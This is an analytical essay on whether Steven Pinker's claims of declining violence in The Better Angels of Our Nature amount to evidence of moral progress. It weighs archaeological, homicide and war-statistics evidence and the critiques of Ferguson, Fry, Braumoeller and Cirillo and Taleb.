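# Pinker's The Better Angels of Our Nature as evidence of long-run moral progress

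## What did Pinker claim, and what would make it evidence of moral progress?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that almost every kind of violence, from war between states to the spanking of children, has declined over the long run. In a sequel, *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he extended the argument to health, wealth, safety, democracy and equal rights. Together the books amount to a case for moral progress, meaning improvement in people's moral beliefs, practices or institutions by some stated standard.

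Whether Pinker's evidence shows moral progress is harder to settle than whether his graphs show a decline in violence. People might kill each other less often because the police have become good at catching murderers. That would be good, but it would not mean that anyone cared more about strangers, and it would give no particular reason to expect further moral change.

### Six declines

Pinker sorts his data into six trends. The oldest is the Pacification Process, in which the first agricultural states, beginning about five thousand years ago, suppressed raiding and feuding among the stateless societies they absorbed, and the rate of violent death fell roughly fivefold. Part of his evidence comes from prehistoric skeletons. In those he tabulates, violence accounts for 15 per cent of deaths on average, with single sites ranging from 0 to 60 per cent. He puts the share for the whole world in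 the twentieth century at 3 per cent, counting deaths from wars, genocides and man-made famines. He also cites a more closely matched comparison by the economists Richard Steckel and John Wallis, who examined nine hundred skeletons from the Americas before Columbus and found signs of violent injury in 13.4 per cent of hunter-gatherers and 2.7 per cent of city dwellers. Anthropologists dispute how far such samples represent prehistory.

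The Civilizing Process, a name Pinker borrows from the sociologist Norbert Elias, ran from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Homicide rates in European countries fell tenfold to fiftyfold as kings took over feudal territories and replaced the feud with royal justice. In *The Golden Age of Humanity?*, Pinker and Tupy (2025) put the rate at about 40 killings per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century and about 1 today.

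The Humanitarian Revolution took off in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, with the first organised campaigns against slavery, judicial torture, duelling and sadistic punishment. Pinker's figures for it are mostly counts of laws. In *A History of Violence*, a talk he gave shortly before the book came out, Pinker (2011) says that eighteenth-century English law listed 222 capital offences, including robbing a rabbit warren. The number had fallen to four by 1861.

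During the Long Peace, the period since the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. At the time of the talk, no great powers had fought one another since the Korean War ended in 1953. Western European states, which by Pinker's count had started two new wars a year for six centuries, had fought none among themselves in this period. Statisticians have since asked whether a peace this long could be due to chance.

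Pinker uses "the New Peace" for the decline since 1989 in civil wars, genocides, government repression and terrorism, a trend he calls "more tenuous". In 2005, which he uses as a benchmark, researchers attributed 17,400 deaths worldwide directly to political violence, about 0.03 per cent of all deaths. The Rights Revolutions come last. He dates them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and they gathered speed from the late 1950s. They concern smaller-scale violence against ethnic minorities, women, children, gay people and animals. Lynchings in the United States went from about 150 a year to none, and rape there fell by 80 per cent from the early 1970s.

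### Rates and totals

Most of Pinker's figures for killing are rates, and this greatly affects how events compare. The Second World War killed more people than any other event in history, but when he ranks wars and atrocities by the share of the world's population they killed, it barely makes the top ten.

Researchers who study war use three measures based on battle deaths, which are deaths in fighting between organised armed parties. These usually exclude civilians who die of hunger, disease or massacre. Severity is the total number of battle deaths in a war. Intensity is battle deaths as a share of the combatant countries' prewar population. Prevalence is battle deaths as a share of world population. Two invented wars show how these measures can give different results.

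| | Earlier war | Later war |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Combatants' prewar population | 5 million | 50 million |
| Severity | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Intensity | 2% | 0.6% |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The later war kills three times as many people, but someone living in a combatant country is less than a third as likely to be killed. If the later combatants had only 10 million people between them, intensity would be 3 per cent, which is worse than in the earlier war, but prevalence would still be 0.03 per cent. Prevalence can therefore fall because countries far from the fighting have grown, even if the belligerents behave no better.

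Pinker generally scales wars by world population in his long-range comparisons. Asked about this during his talk, he said that there were arguments both ways, but that choosing among countries lets an analyst push the numbers in any direction. That is a fair defence for the distant past, where the population of a single kingdom is guesswork.

In the book, Pinker calls the choice between rates and totals a moral imponderable, asking whether it is worse to kill half of a population of a hundred or 1 per cent of a billion. He chooses rates because they show the chance that a person alive at the time would become a victim. Pinker's *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, on his website, adds two arguments. The first is that a larger population contains more potential murderers, so if the number of victims stays flat while the population grows, something must have restrained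 them. The second is that anyone who counts only totals must regard every birth as an evil, since any child may one day become a victim. The second argument works only against someone who counts only violent deaths. A person who also counts good lives can welcome births and still think 300,000 deaths worse than 100,000. The first argument is better because it concerns conduct, which is what a claim of moral progress is about. The total is still the right measure of the amount of suffering in the world.

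### Five forces

Pinker does not think human nature has changed. He cites surveys in which a third of male American university students and about 15 per cent of female students report frequent fantasies of killing someone they dislike. On his account, people have always had motives both for and against violence, and five historical forces have increasingly favoured the peaceable motives.

- **The state**, which he calls the Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes, claims a monopoly on legitimate force. It takes the profit out of attacking others and removes the need for private revenge.
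- **Commerce** makes other people worth more alive than dead.
- **Feminization** is growing respect for the interests and values of women. Since men commit most violence, cultures that give women power tend to stop glorifying it.
- **Cosmopolitanism** covers literacy, mobility and mass media, which lead people to see things from the point of view of someone unlike themselves.
- **The "escalator of reason"** is the growing application of knowledge and rationality to human affairs, until people treat violence as a problem to solve and find it harder to put their own interests first.

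Pinker does not present the decline in violence as a law of history. He writes on the first page of his preface that it "is not guaranteed to continue".

### Has moral concern widened?

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests people treat as mattering morally. Pinker takes the idea of an expanding circle from the philosopher Peter Singer, and much of Pinker's evidence for the expansion comes from changes in the law. By his dates, the last countries to abolish slavery were Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1980, so it is now illegal everywhere. The major states of the time abolished judicial torture, most of them in the eighteenth century. In *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of *Enlightenment Now*, he reports that half the world's countries once had laws discriminating against racial minorities, but by 2018 more countries had policies favouring minorities than policies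 discriminating against them. Women could vote in only one country in 1900, but by 2018 they could vote everywhere men could, with one exception. Governments have continued to repeal laws against homosexuality.

Critics point out that human trafficking persists and that the United States tortured prisoners after 2001. Pinker replies that a secret practice condemned by nearly everyone is vastly different from an open institution that nearly everyone accepts. He seems right as far as moral progress is concerned, because a society that has outlawed slavery has changed its institutions and professed beliefs, even if some of its members still practice it in secret.

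Attitudes and habits have changed too. In polls, the share of white Americans who would move if a black family moved in next door, or who want separate schools, has fallen close to zero. Approval of spanking has fallen in the United States, Sweden and New Zealand. Americans hunt less, more of them are vegetarian, and film-makers harm fewer animals, though none of these measures covers the treatment of animals in factory farms. Some survey results in *Enlightenment Now* are less favourable. In 2018 a fifth of Americans still thought women should return to traditional roles, and a tenth opposed interracial dating. Pinker gives weight to the greater tolerance of young people, which he treats as a sign of what is to come. Polls record what people will admit to an interviewer, but a change in what they are ashamed to admit is also a kind of moral change.

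Some of the 2018 figures have since changed. Extreme poverty fell from just under 10 per cent of humanity to below 9 per cent by late 2025, according to Pinker and Tupy. In 2018 Pinker wrote that two-thirds of the world's countries, with two-thirds of its people, were democratic. But in an October 2024 interview with Aiden Singh (2024), *Steven Pinker On Enlightenment Values, Liberal Democracy, & Human Progress*, he called the democratic decline real and estimated that it had taken the world back to the early 2000s, or perhaps 2010. He cited declines in Hungary, Turkey, Russia and, to some extent, the United States. The world is still far more democratic than in the 1970s, when he counts 33 democracies.

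His assessment of peace has also become less favorable. The Harvard Gazette (2015) reported that he told a student audience that year that only one of the declines, in civil wars, had reversed. Ten years later, at Davos, he acknowledged setbacks in peace and democracy but maintained that they had not erased the long-term gains, according to a summary from Digital Watch, *The Arc of Progress in the 21st Century* (2025).

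### From less violence to moral progress

To get from these data to an expectation of further moral progress takes five claims:

1. Violence per head fell.
2. Moral concern widened.
3. The widening of concern helped cause the fall in violence.
4. The change is an improvement by a standard that is not merely our own.
5. The causes will go on working.

Pinker explicitly claims that violence fell and that concern for others widened. These are separate claims, since his own material on genocide shows that concern can widen while mass killing continues. The Holocaust happened in the twentieth century, which he observes was also when people coined the word "genocide" and perpetrators began to deny such killings instead of boasting of them.

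Pinker does not attribute every decline in violence to better morals. He credits the Pacification Process to rulers who had no benevolent interest in their subjects and stamped out feuds because the deaths reduced their tax base, much as a farmer stops his cattle from killing each other. He attributes the Civilizing Process to royal justice and trade. *Pinker the Prophet*, a review in The National Interest, argues that states and commerce may have lowered homicide unintentionally before the Enlightenment, but that from then on people deliberately built arrangements to reduce violence and protect the rights of at least some others. If so, the two oldest declines, which are also among the steepest, are poor evidence of better morals, even though they benefited the people who would otherwise have been murdered.

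Pinker does argue that concern for others drove the Humanitarian Revolution, and he bases this on timing. English incomes were nearly flat until the nineteenth century, so affluence cannot explain reforms that came mostly in the eighteenth. Printing had taken off earlier. The efficiency of book production had risen twenty-five-fold by 1700, and most Englishmen could read soon afterwards. Pinker suggests that reading history, journalism and fiction gave people practice in seeing through other people's eyes. He cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and others in which reading a person's words increased empathy for that person and for the group they belonged to. The timing rules out affluence but doesn't establish Pinker's own explanation, because much else changed in the eighteenth century. His case gets a little support from the fact that European countries had largely stopped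 executing people before they abolished the death penalty, so the change in law cannot have caused the change in practice. Pinker himself hedges, writing that "to the extent that" ideas drove the decline, they were the ideas of Enlightenment humanism.

Pinker also makes the fourth claim, about the standard, and has made it more fully in recent years. Pinker and Tupy start from the fact that each of us claims a right to our own well-being, since nobody who was dead or starving could deliberate about anything. They add that we live among others who can help or hurt us, and that none of us can expect to be taken seriously if we say that we may hurt others but they may not hurt us, just because we are who we are. They conclude that morality follows from self-interest, sociality and impartiality.

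The argument rules out one bad reason, which oppressors seldom give. A slaveholder says that the people he enslaves are different in some way that matters. Answering him requires showing that the difference is imaginary or irrelevant, and impartiality alone shows neither. Pinker has part of an answer, because he thinks the spread of knowledge destroyed such false beliefs. It is less clear how the argument applies to animals, who cannot take part in the conversation, or to someone powerful enough not to need to persuade anybody. *Pinker and Tupy tout worldwide progress, espouse an objective morality* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, accepts the data on progress but rejects the claim that morality is objective. *What Is Moral Progress?* presents a more modest position, that any account of moral progress is provisional because we may yet discover errors in our idea of what progress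 is.

One could also ask the people who lived through the change whether it made life better. Pinker quotes an Auyana man in New Guinea who said life was better under colonial government because he could leave his house in the morning without fear of being shot. The wish not to be murdered is about as widely shared as any standard, but giving up revenge has less support. In one cross-cultural survey, people in 95 per cent of societies endorsed taking a life for a life, and by that code a man who leaves his brother's killer to the courts has become morally worse. So the fourth claim is easier to defend for some of the six trends than for others.

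Pinker has become more willing to predict that the causes of the decline in violence will keep working. In his answers to readers, he insists that a past decrease in violence and a future one are "different claims", and that he is defending only the past one. He still predicts that slavery and the burning of heretics will not return any time soon, and that capital punishment and violence against women will probably keep declining, because international shaming campaigns have tended to succeed in the long run. He declines to make predictions about terrorism, civil wars or crime. By 2018, in *The Future of Progress*, he extends the forecast to moral progress in general. He calls his optimism the view of the future "most grounded in historical reality", because the indicators of progress accumulate and none of them is cyclical.

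But that argument relies on the shape of the curves, and its strength depends on what causes them. Pinker seems to agree. He told Singh in 2024 that the default is no progress, and that liberal democracy and Enlightenment values make progress possible but don't guarantee it. He also credits democracy, trade and international organisations with keeping the peace since 1945. Democracy's recent decline is therefore both a loss in itself and a weakening of something he thinks helps prevent war.

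## Do the declines before the twentieth century survive scrutiny?

The oldest of Pinker's declines has the weakest data behind it. Nobody kept records for nearly all of our species' roughly 300,000 years, so researchers have to estimate rates of killing from bones or from anthropologists' studies of foragers over the past century or two. The records for medieval and modern Europe are much better, and critics argue more about whose deaths they leave out.

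### How violent was prehistory?

Many of Pinker's prehistoric figures come from a paper on a different question, *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009). In it, the economist Samuel Bowles asked whether fighting between ancient groups killed enough people to have favoured altruists, whose willingness to take risks would help their group win. To answer this, he needed the share of deaths due to war. He defined war broadly, as any event in which a coalition from one group tries to harm one or more members of another, so the ambush of a single man counts. He examined 34 sources and discarded those he judged unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate, which left 8 ethnographic and 15 archaeological ones. In each set, war accounted for a mean of 14 per cent of adult deaths. Single cases ranged from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 per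 cent at a cemetery in Nubia.

Bowles warned that the figures could be too high or too low. Archaeologists may be keener to publish on graves that show violence. But many wounds leave no trace on a skeleton. US Army surgeons in the Indian Wars found that fewer than a third of arrows struck bone.

Pinker's average of 15 per cent comes from a list of 21 entries that combines Bowles's sites with others from the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley. In *Pinker's List*, the anthropologist Brian Ferguson (2013) checked all 21 and kept 14. He dropped three that duplicated other entries, three with only one violent death each, which might have been an ordinary murder, and Gobero, which had none. The seven discarded cases average about 9 per cent, so removing them raises Pinker's average.

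Ferguson's stronger complaint is that the other 14 are far from a fair sample. One is Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers killed about 60 per cent of a village in the fourteenth century. Four more come from the Pacific coast of North America, which was unusually warlike. By contrast, among 173 skeletons from the southern Great Plains before AD 500, only one shows signs of a violent death. The list mostly records where archaeologists found massacres and wars, so it is a poor guide to how often they happened.

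The ethnographic figures have a different problem, which is that they count some killings by outsiders as warfare. The anthropologist Douglas Fry raised this objection, and his are the most damaging in *Is War Declining?*, a set of notes by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2021). All 46 deaths that Bowles counted as warfare among the Ache of Paraguay appear in the original study as "shot by Paraguayan". Among the Hiwi, the killers were Venezuelan ranchers who wanted Hiwi land. These two peoples had the highest and third-highest rates in Bowles's sample. Fry also removed two other societies, one because it farmed and one because it was partly settled and hierarchical, and arrived at an average of 7 per cent. Bowles's table gives that result if the Ache and Hiwi stay in the sample with no war deaths, but the average is 10 per cent if they are dropped and only four societies remain. With so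 few societies, neither average is very reliable.

Fry and Patrik Söderberg then studied 21 mobile forager societies drawn from a standard cross-cultural sample. In about half of them, no killing involved more than one killer. Bowles replied that all these societies were living under states, which had an interest in stopping the fighting. A detailed history of the Inupiaq of Alaska shows very frequent violence between groups before the state took control, while the northern peoples in Fry's sample have almost none. Bowles's reply is a good one, but it weakens the evidence for both sides. Contact with states led to the murder of the Ache and probably pacified the Inupiaq, so observed foragers may be either more or less violent than their ancestors.

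In a 2016 study in *Nature*, José María Gómez and colleagues compared how often different mammal species kill their own kind, and inferred from our place in the family tree that about 2 per cent of deaths at the origin of our species were killings by other humans. Both sides welcomed the study. Ferguson, in Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, pointed out that it also found about 2 per cent in its oldest human populations, far below the usual 15 to 25 per cent. Pinker, in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, cites it as confirming that societies without states were more violent than societies with them.

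Both readings are possible because Ferguson is asking whether war is as old as humanity, while Pinker is asking whether governments reduce violence. For that purpose, Pinker groups foragers with farmers and herders who had no government. He has also argued that his opponents have made concessions. In Why Evolution Is True's *Steve Pinker on John Horgan's view of war* (2016), he quotes Ferguson acknowledging that violence and war existed before states and before agriculture.

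*Violence Before Agriculture*, by Thomson and Halstead, is the most thorough attempt to estimate how violent life was before farming. Pinker reviewed it before publication. Thomson and Halstead kept only the foragers most likely to resemble people before farming, and assembled data on 13,732 skeletons from pre-agricultural societies. They preferred to count violent deaths per 100,000 people per year rather than the share of deaths due to violence, because a 10 per cent share means a much higher yearly risk where most people die young than where most reach old age. At the forager death rate they use, about 3,000 per 100,000 a year, Pinker's 15 per cent would be 450 violent deaths per 100,000 a year, which is far higher than their own estimates.

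| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Foragers observed by anthropologists (median) | 124 |
| Pre-agricultural skeletons | 103 |
| Early farmers without states (skeletons) | 277 |
| Small-scale farmers observed by anthropologists (median) | 595 |
| World, twentieth century | 75 |
| World, 2000–2019 | 8 |

Pinker accepts the downward revision and says that his key conclusions stand. I think he is right about farmers without governments, because the gap between them and the twentieth century is large. The gap between foragers and the twentieth century is much smaller, a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, and Thomson and Halstead think that better medical care might account for it. The underlying numbers are also shaky, because the forager median comes from eight societies, only 154 of the skeletons are more than 14,000 years old, and correcting for wounds that leave no mark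 on bone took a good deal of guesswork. On this evidence, violence rose with farming and fell under states, so the Pacification Process reversed a rise in violence that had begun a few thousand years earlier.

Even that pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Soltysiak (2023) examined more than 3,500 skeletons and found that violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, fell steadily until 1500 BCE, and then rose again for a thousand years. A wider review of skull injuries by Eisner and Peng (2026), summarised in Stats and Society's *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so*, also found rises and falls instead of a single decline. Some of the worst periods were civil wars and imperial collapses, while in the southern Andes, settled villages without a state had the lowest rates of all. States do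 seem to reduce killing when they work, but the effect can disappear when they fail, which weakens the case for treating the decline as a permanent gain.

### Small groups and large ones

Another objection is that the numbers, even if correct, are not evidence of how violent people were. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found that the share of a population killed in war falls as the population gets larger. According to Mogensen's summary, this holds among states, non-state societies and even chimpanzees. Rahul Oka and colleagues, whom Vridar's *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature and the History* (2019) quotes, argue similarly that the lower risk in large societies "might not be driven by any better or worse angels of our nature" and could simply follow from logistics and group size.

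Suppose a band of 100 people has 25 men who can fight. All of them go on a raid and two die, which is 8 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of the band. A state of 10 million can't send a quarter of its people to war, because somebody has to grow the food and carry it to the army. Suppose it raises 100,000 soldiers and loses a fifth of them. Those 20,000 deaths are 0.2 per cent of its population. The state's soldiers were more likely to die than the band's fighters, but the share of its population killed was a tenth of the band's.

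Chance also matters more in small groups. One killing reduces the band by 1 per cent, while the state would have to lose 100,000 people to shrink by the same proportion. Averaging over enough bands removes this effect. If each of 100,000 bands loses one person every ten years, that makes 10,000 deaths a year among 10 million people, or 100 per 100,000. But small samples produce the most extreme percentages, so the effect remains in a list of sites that researchers noticed because they were violent, and here the scaling objection reinforces Ferguson's.

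A person born into a band still runs a higher risk of violent death, so the claim that violence per head fell survives. The objection casts doubt on the step from a lower rate to better conduct. Pinker could answer that getting 10 million people to live in one society without constant fighting is an achievement, since the 100,000 bands have nobody to stop them raiding each other. I think that is true, but it is an argument for government rather than evidence of better conduct.

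### An Lushan, and whether to count rates or totals

Dividing by population also lets a poorly documented medieval event outrank the world wars. In Pinker's list of history's worst atrocities, adjusted for world population, the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763 ranks well above the Second World War. He puts its death toll at 36 million, based on Chinese censuses taken before and after the revolt. Mogensen calls this figure implausible because the war wrecked the administration that did the counting. Tang officials no longer controlled much of the country, and many of the people missing from the second census may have been alive but uncounted.

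The size of the error determines whether the An Lushan rebellion still ranks above the Second World War. If the war killed 55 million people in a world of 2.4 billion, and the world's population in the eighth century was about 215 million, the rebellion would have had to kill about 5 million people to equal the war's share of humanity. Adjusting for duration as well, eight years against six, raises that to between 6 and 7 million. A fifth of Pinker's figure would therefore keep An Lushan ahead on both measures, while a tenth would put it behind on both.

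Duration matters more for the Middle Eastern slave trade, which also ranks above the Second World War but lasted about twelve centuries. Mogensen reports that the Second World War killed a larger share of the world's population per year than any other event of the past thousand years, and possibly of all time, depending on what one believes about the An Lushan Revolt. I don't think the ranking is much evidence that the twentieth century was less violent than earlier ones.

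Some critics reject rates altogether. In *Book Review*, published in *Scientific American*, the psychologist Robert Epstein asks why we should be content with a merely relative decline. He writes that, by Pinker's logic, two million war deaths in a year would be acceptable once the world has nine billion people. The example fails because two million out of nine billion is 22 per 100,000, nearly three times the rate for all violent deaths in 2000–2019, and so would be a disaster by Pinker's own measure.

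The moral question behind it is still fair. Rates measure how safe people are and totals measure how much they suffer, and Pinker himself calls the choice between them imponderable. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whom Mogensen quotes, sensibly held that the choice depends on what one wants to know. Prevalence, the share of the world's population killed in battle, measures war as a public health problem. But it is a poor measure of how readily people resort to war, which is what a claim about moral progress has to establish.

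### Homicide in Europe

The evidence for the fall in European homicide is much stronger. The criminologist Eisner assembled the main data set, which goes back to the fourteenth century for England and Germany, according to Baten and Steckel. The earliest English figures come from coroners, who held inquests into sudden and suspicious deaths and recorded them in rolls. Historians count the killings in the rolls and divide by an estimate of the local population. For later periods they use court records, and then national statistics on causes of death.

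Estimates of medieval homicide rates can go wrong at every stage. The population figures are themselves estimates, and in a small town a few deaths change the rate considerably. Oxford had about 6,000 inhabitants, so one extra killing a year adds 17 per 100,000. Court records may also miss killings for which nobody stood trial. But lost rolls and unreported murders would make the medieval rates too low, and so understate the decline.

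Recent work has lowered the medieval homicide estimate but still shows a decline. *Broken Skulls and the State!*, an essay on several new data sets, reports estimates that Eisner and colleagues published in 2025 from fourteenth-century inquests. London and York had 20 to 30 homicides per 100,000 people a year, and Oxford had 90 to 100. Pinker and Tupy's average of 40 is therefore too high for London and York, but even 20 is far above today's rate of about 1.

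Medicine accounts for part of the change, because doctors now save people who would once have died of their wounds. Thomson and Halstead cite a study arguing that American murder rates would be three to five times higher with the trauma care of 1960. Multiplying today's European rate by five would still leave a fourfold to sixfold fall since medieval London. The real correction could be larger, because medieval care was far worse than care in 1960. But most of the decline in Eisner's series came before 1900, when surgeons had no antibiotics or blood transfusions.

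I think this is the best supported of the early declines. The evidence comes from records of individual deaths in the same countries over six centuries, and the fall is too large for the known errors to explain. The records are less helpful in explaining why people killed each other less. Three-quarters of the recorded victims and perpetrators in Oxford were clerics, mostly students, whom the ordinary courts could not try. Arrest rates were lowest there and highest in London. The three cities shared a religion and a legal tradition, and presumably had similar ideas about killing, so the difference in their homicide rates probably had more to do with enforcement and the number of young single men than with morals. Eisner has also linked the long decline to the spread of books, which fits Pinker's account of widening sympathy better, but literacy spread at the same time as courts and policing.

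A state strong enough to suppress murder can also raise an army. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* suggests that growing state power may have reduced everyday violence while increasing the risk of rare, extreme violence, which would offset some or all of the gain. Homicide rates leave out war deaths, so they can't show whether this happened.

### The historians' case

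A group of historians set out their objections in a 2018 special issue of *Historical Reflections*, which they later expanded into a book, *The Darker Angels of Our Nature*. The anthropologist Marie-Françoise Guédon goes through the book's chapters in a review of the same title and largely agrees with them.

Daniel Lord Smail objects that Pinker uses deaths as a stand-in for violence in general. This works only if deaths rise and fall with other kinds of violence, and official counts of homicide and war may not track slavery, torture, imprisonment or domestic abuse. Other scholars would also include "structural" violence, meaning the harm that poverty and inequality do without physical force. Pinker replies to readers on his website that he means violence in the dictionary sense of physical force that people use to injure others. He says that inequality and pollution may be bad, but that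 calling them violence confuses moralising with understanding, and that nobody can write a coherent book about bad things in general.

That seems a good reason to leave structural harm out of a history of violence. But Smail's examples are mostly physical force, so it doesn't resolve his objection. Pinker discusses slavery and torture at length, but he has no count of their victims comparable to the homicide series. Leaving out structural harm is also a bigger problem when the subject is moral progress. A society that flogged fewer workers and let more of them starve would look better on Pinker's graphs, but few people would say its morals had improved.

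Dag Lindström objects that most long-run homicide figures come from western and northern Europe, and that Pinker treats the rest of the world as following the same path later. Pinker's 2022 update points to a wider pattern, citing the atrocity researcher Matthew White's finding that the breakdown of authority has killed more people than its exercise. Skeletons from the Middle East and the Andes give Pinker some support, since violence there often fell under strong states. But they don't show six centuries of sustained decline, and Lindström's objection still holds for homicide outside Europe.

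Colonial violence is a harder case. Guédon says that in her work with Indigenous societies she has seen violence increase rapidly with the arrival of the state. Eric Weitz adds that Enlightenment thinkers divided humanity into civilised and barbarian peoples, which helped to justify violence against those they considered barbarians. Pinker's own list of atrocities includes the destruction of Native American peoples, the Atlantic slave trade and famines in British India, and in his update he calls the early states "nasty, slave-holding, human-sacrificing theocracies". In *Enlightenment Now* he concedes that some Enlightenment thinkers were racists and slaveholders, but he defends their ideas separately from their conduct.

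The homicide series still has a gap, because English coroners counted only killings in England. A settler who killed people in Virginia or Tasmania does not appear in their rolls, so England could become much safer while its subjects killed many people abroad. The decline in homicide is real for the people it covers, but it is weak evidence that Europeans had come to care about a wider range of human beings.

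Joanna Bourke's *The Rise and Rise of Sexual Violence* challenges a more recent trend, the 80 per cent fall in rape in the United States. Pinker takes it from a government survey that asks a sample of residents whether they have been victims of crime. The survey leaves out homeless people and those in prisons, hospitals and barracks, all of whom may be at high risk. Bourke finds the omission of prisoners especially important because Pinker credits part of the decline to locking up more rapists, who may go on to attack other inmates. These omissions matter, but they are probably too small to cancel the trend. If the survey misses 2 per cent of the population, those people would now have to be raped at about forty times the old general rate for the true rate not to have fallen at all.

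Bourke also points out that rapes reported to the British police rose from 1,842 in 1985 to 13,133 in 2007. She anticipates Pinker's likely reply, that victims have become more willing to come forward, and answers that most still do not, citing the American survey, in which 63 per cent of completed rapes between 1992 and 2000 went unreported. But that figure doesn't show whether victims report more often than they used to, which is the point in dispute. A survey that asks people directly is a better guide to the trend than police records, despite its gaps.

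Her best argument responds to Pinker's claim that every level of the criminal justice system now has a mandate to take sexual assault seriously. She replies that a mandate may not change what officers do. In Britain, she says, 24 per cent of reported rapes led to a conviction in 1985, compared with one in twenty by the time she wrote. But her own figures also imply that the number of convictions rose from roughly 440 in 1985 to 1,200 in 2015–16, even though each reported rape was much less likely to lead to one.

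## Has war declined, or has the world been lucky since 1945?

The fall in homicide does not show whether war has also declined. The debate about war is mostly about the Long Peace among the great powers since 1945 and the New Peace since the end of the Cold War.

### Richardson's model

Much of the statistical debate starts from the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who studied the wars of 1820 to 1945. He found that wars began at random but at a constant average rate, so the chance of a new war in any year did not depend on how long peace had lasted. He also found that their sizes followed a power law, meaning that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x<sup>−α</sup>, for some constant α greater than 1. Together these patterns form a stationary model, one whose probabilities do not change over time.

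Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the model on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new war started every 1.91 years on average, and for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths he estimated α at 1.53. On that estimate, about 30 per cent of wars that reach a given size go on to reach ten times that size, so about 30 per cent of those that kill 10,000 soldiers go on to kill 100,000, and about 30 per cent of those go on to kill a million. This is a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total.

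War sizes have a fat tail, meaning that a few rare wars are far larger than the rest, so a period without one is weak evidence of safety. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, used a list of wars both between and within states. Of the 362 that began between 1816 and 1945, two (about 0.6 per cent) were at least as large as the First World War. None of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007 came close to that size. The chance of this was 31 per cent if the risk per war had stayed the same, and 100 per cent if such huge wars had become impossible in 1945. The postwar record is therefore only about three times as likely if the danger vanished as if nothing changed, which shouldn't do much to persuade a sceptic.

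### One in a thousand, or one in four?

Pinker thought the peace among great powers had lasted too long to be luck. He put the chance of a 65-year stretch with only one war between them (the Korean War) at one in a thousand, using their wars from 1495 to 1945 as a baseline. Braumoeller, whose book *Only the Dead* (2019) is a statistical reply to the claim that war is declining, put the chance of seven peaceful decades at 24.3 per cent. The difference puzzled Mogensen because both men relied mainly on the same catalogue of wars, which the political scientist Jack Levy published in 1983.

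Braumoeller assumed a 2 per cent chance of war each year. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without war is 0.98 to the power of 70, or about 24 per cent. It falls below 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after about 150 years, so he said that peace would have to last that long to prove anything.

Pinker's figure implies a much higher rate. If m is the number of wars expected in 65 years, the chance of seeing one or none is e<sup>−m</sup>(1 + m). This chance is one in a thousand when m is about 9.2, or 0.14 wars a year, which is seven times Braumoeller's rate.

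Levy's list of wars, which Goldstein reprints in *Data Analysis 3*, shows where the two rates come from. Of its 119 wars, 64 had great powers on both sides, and only one of those, Korea, came after 1945. The other 63 took place over 451 years, or 0.14 a year, so Pinker counted every war between great powers. Braumoeller said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had counted only "systemic" wars, those involving most of the great powers, which come about once every 50 years. The reprinted list doesn't label these, but it gives the number of great powers in each war. Twelve wars up to 1945 involved five or more. Two of them are phases of the Thirty Years' War, and one is the foreign intervention in the Russian Civil War. Merging the two phases and dropping the intervention leaves ten wars, or 0.022 a year, which is close to Braumoeller's 2 per cent.

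Braumoeller explained the clash slightly differently, saying that Pinker's figure concerned wars involving a single great power. But Levy lists 114 wars up to 1945 that involved at least one great power, and at that rate the chance of at most one such war in 65 years would be about one in a million.

Both calculations are correct, and Pinker's choice of wars fits the usual definition of the Long Peace better. The weakness in his calculation is that it assumes wars began at a constant rate. Of the 63 wars between great powers before the Korean War, 27 began before 1600 and only eight between 1816 and 1945. At the later rate, the chance of one or none in 65 years is about 9 per cent. Pinker also tried a baseline starting in 1815 and got less than 0.4 per cent, but he switched to counting wars with a great power on at least one side. He reasonably objected that the later baseline gives too much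 weight to the peaceful nineteenth century, though it also includes both world wars. The Long Peace is still surprising, but one in ten is a better estimate of its probability than one in a thousand.

### Two thousand years of conflict

The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about rare events and risk, went further and denied that the data show any trend. They collected 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudica's revolt against the Romans to 2015, and found that a stationary model, in which the probabilities do not change over time, fitted the whole series. *Pinker versus Taleb* (Spagat, 2017) quotes their conclusion that there is "no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk".

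Spagat and van Weezel respond with the example of a coin that is fair for the first 500 flips and then lands heads only 30 per cent of the time for the last 65. Over all 565 flips it should give about 270 heads, while a fair coin would average 282 or 283. Chance produces a gap that large more than a quarter of the time, so a test of the whole series would not show that the coin had changed. But the last 65 flips should give only 19 or 20 heads instead of 32 or 33, which would happen about once in a thousand tries with a fair coin. Cirillo and Taleb tested the whole series of wars, but only a separate test of the later years can detect a change after 1945. They had also refused to let other researchers see their data.

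In a follow-up note, *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb examined the postwar years. He started with the Second World War, scaling its death toll to today's population to get 227 million, and simulated 100,000 random sequences of later conflicts. He fitted a straight line to each sequence. The line through the real data fell by 156,000 deaths per conflict, well within the range that chance produced. But this test couldn't have detected the change in dispute. If all of the roughly 206 later conflicts had killed nobody, the line would have fallen by only about 32,000 deaths per conflict, which is even less remarkable.

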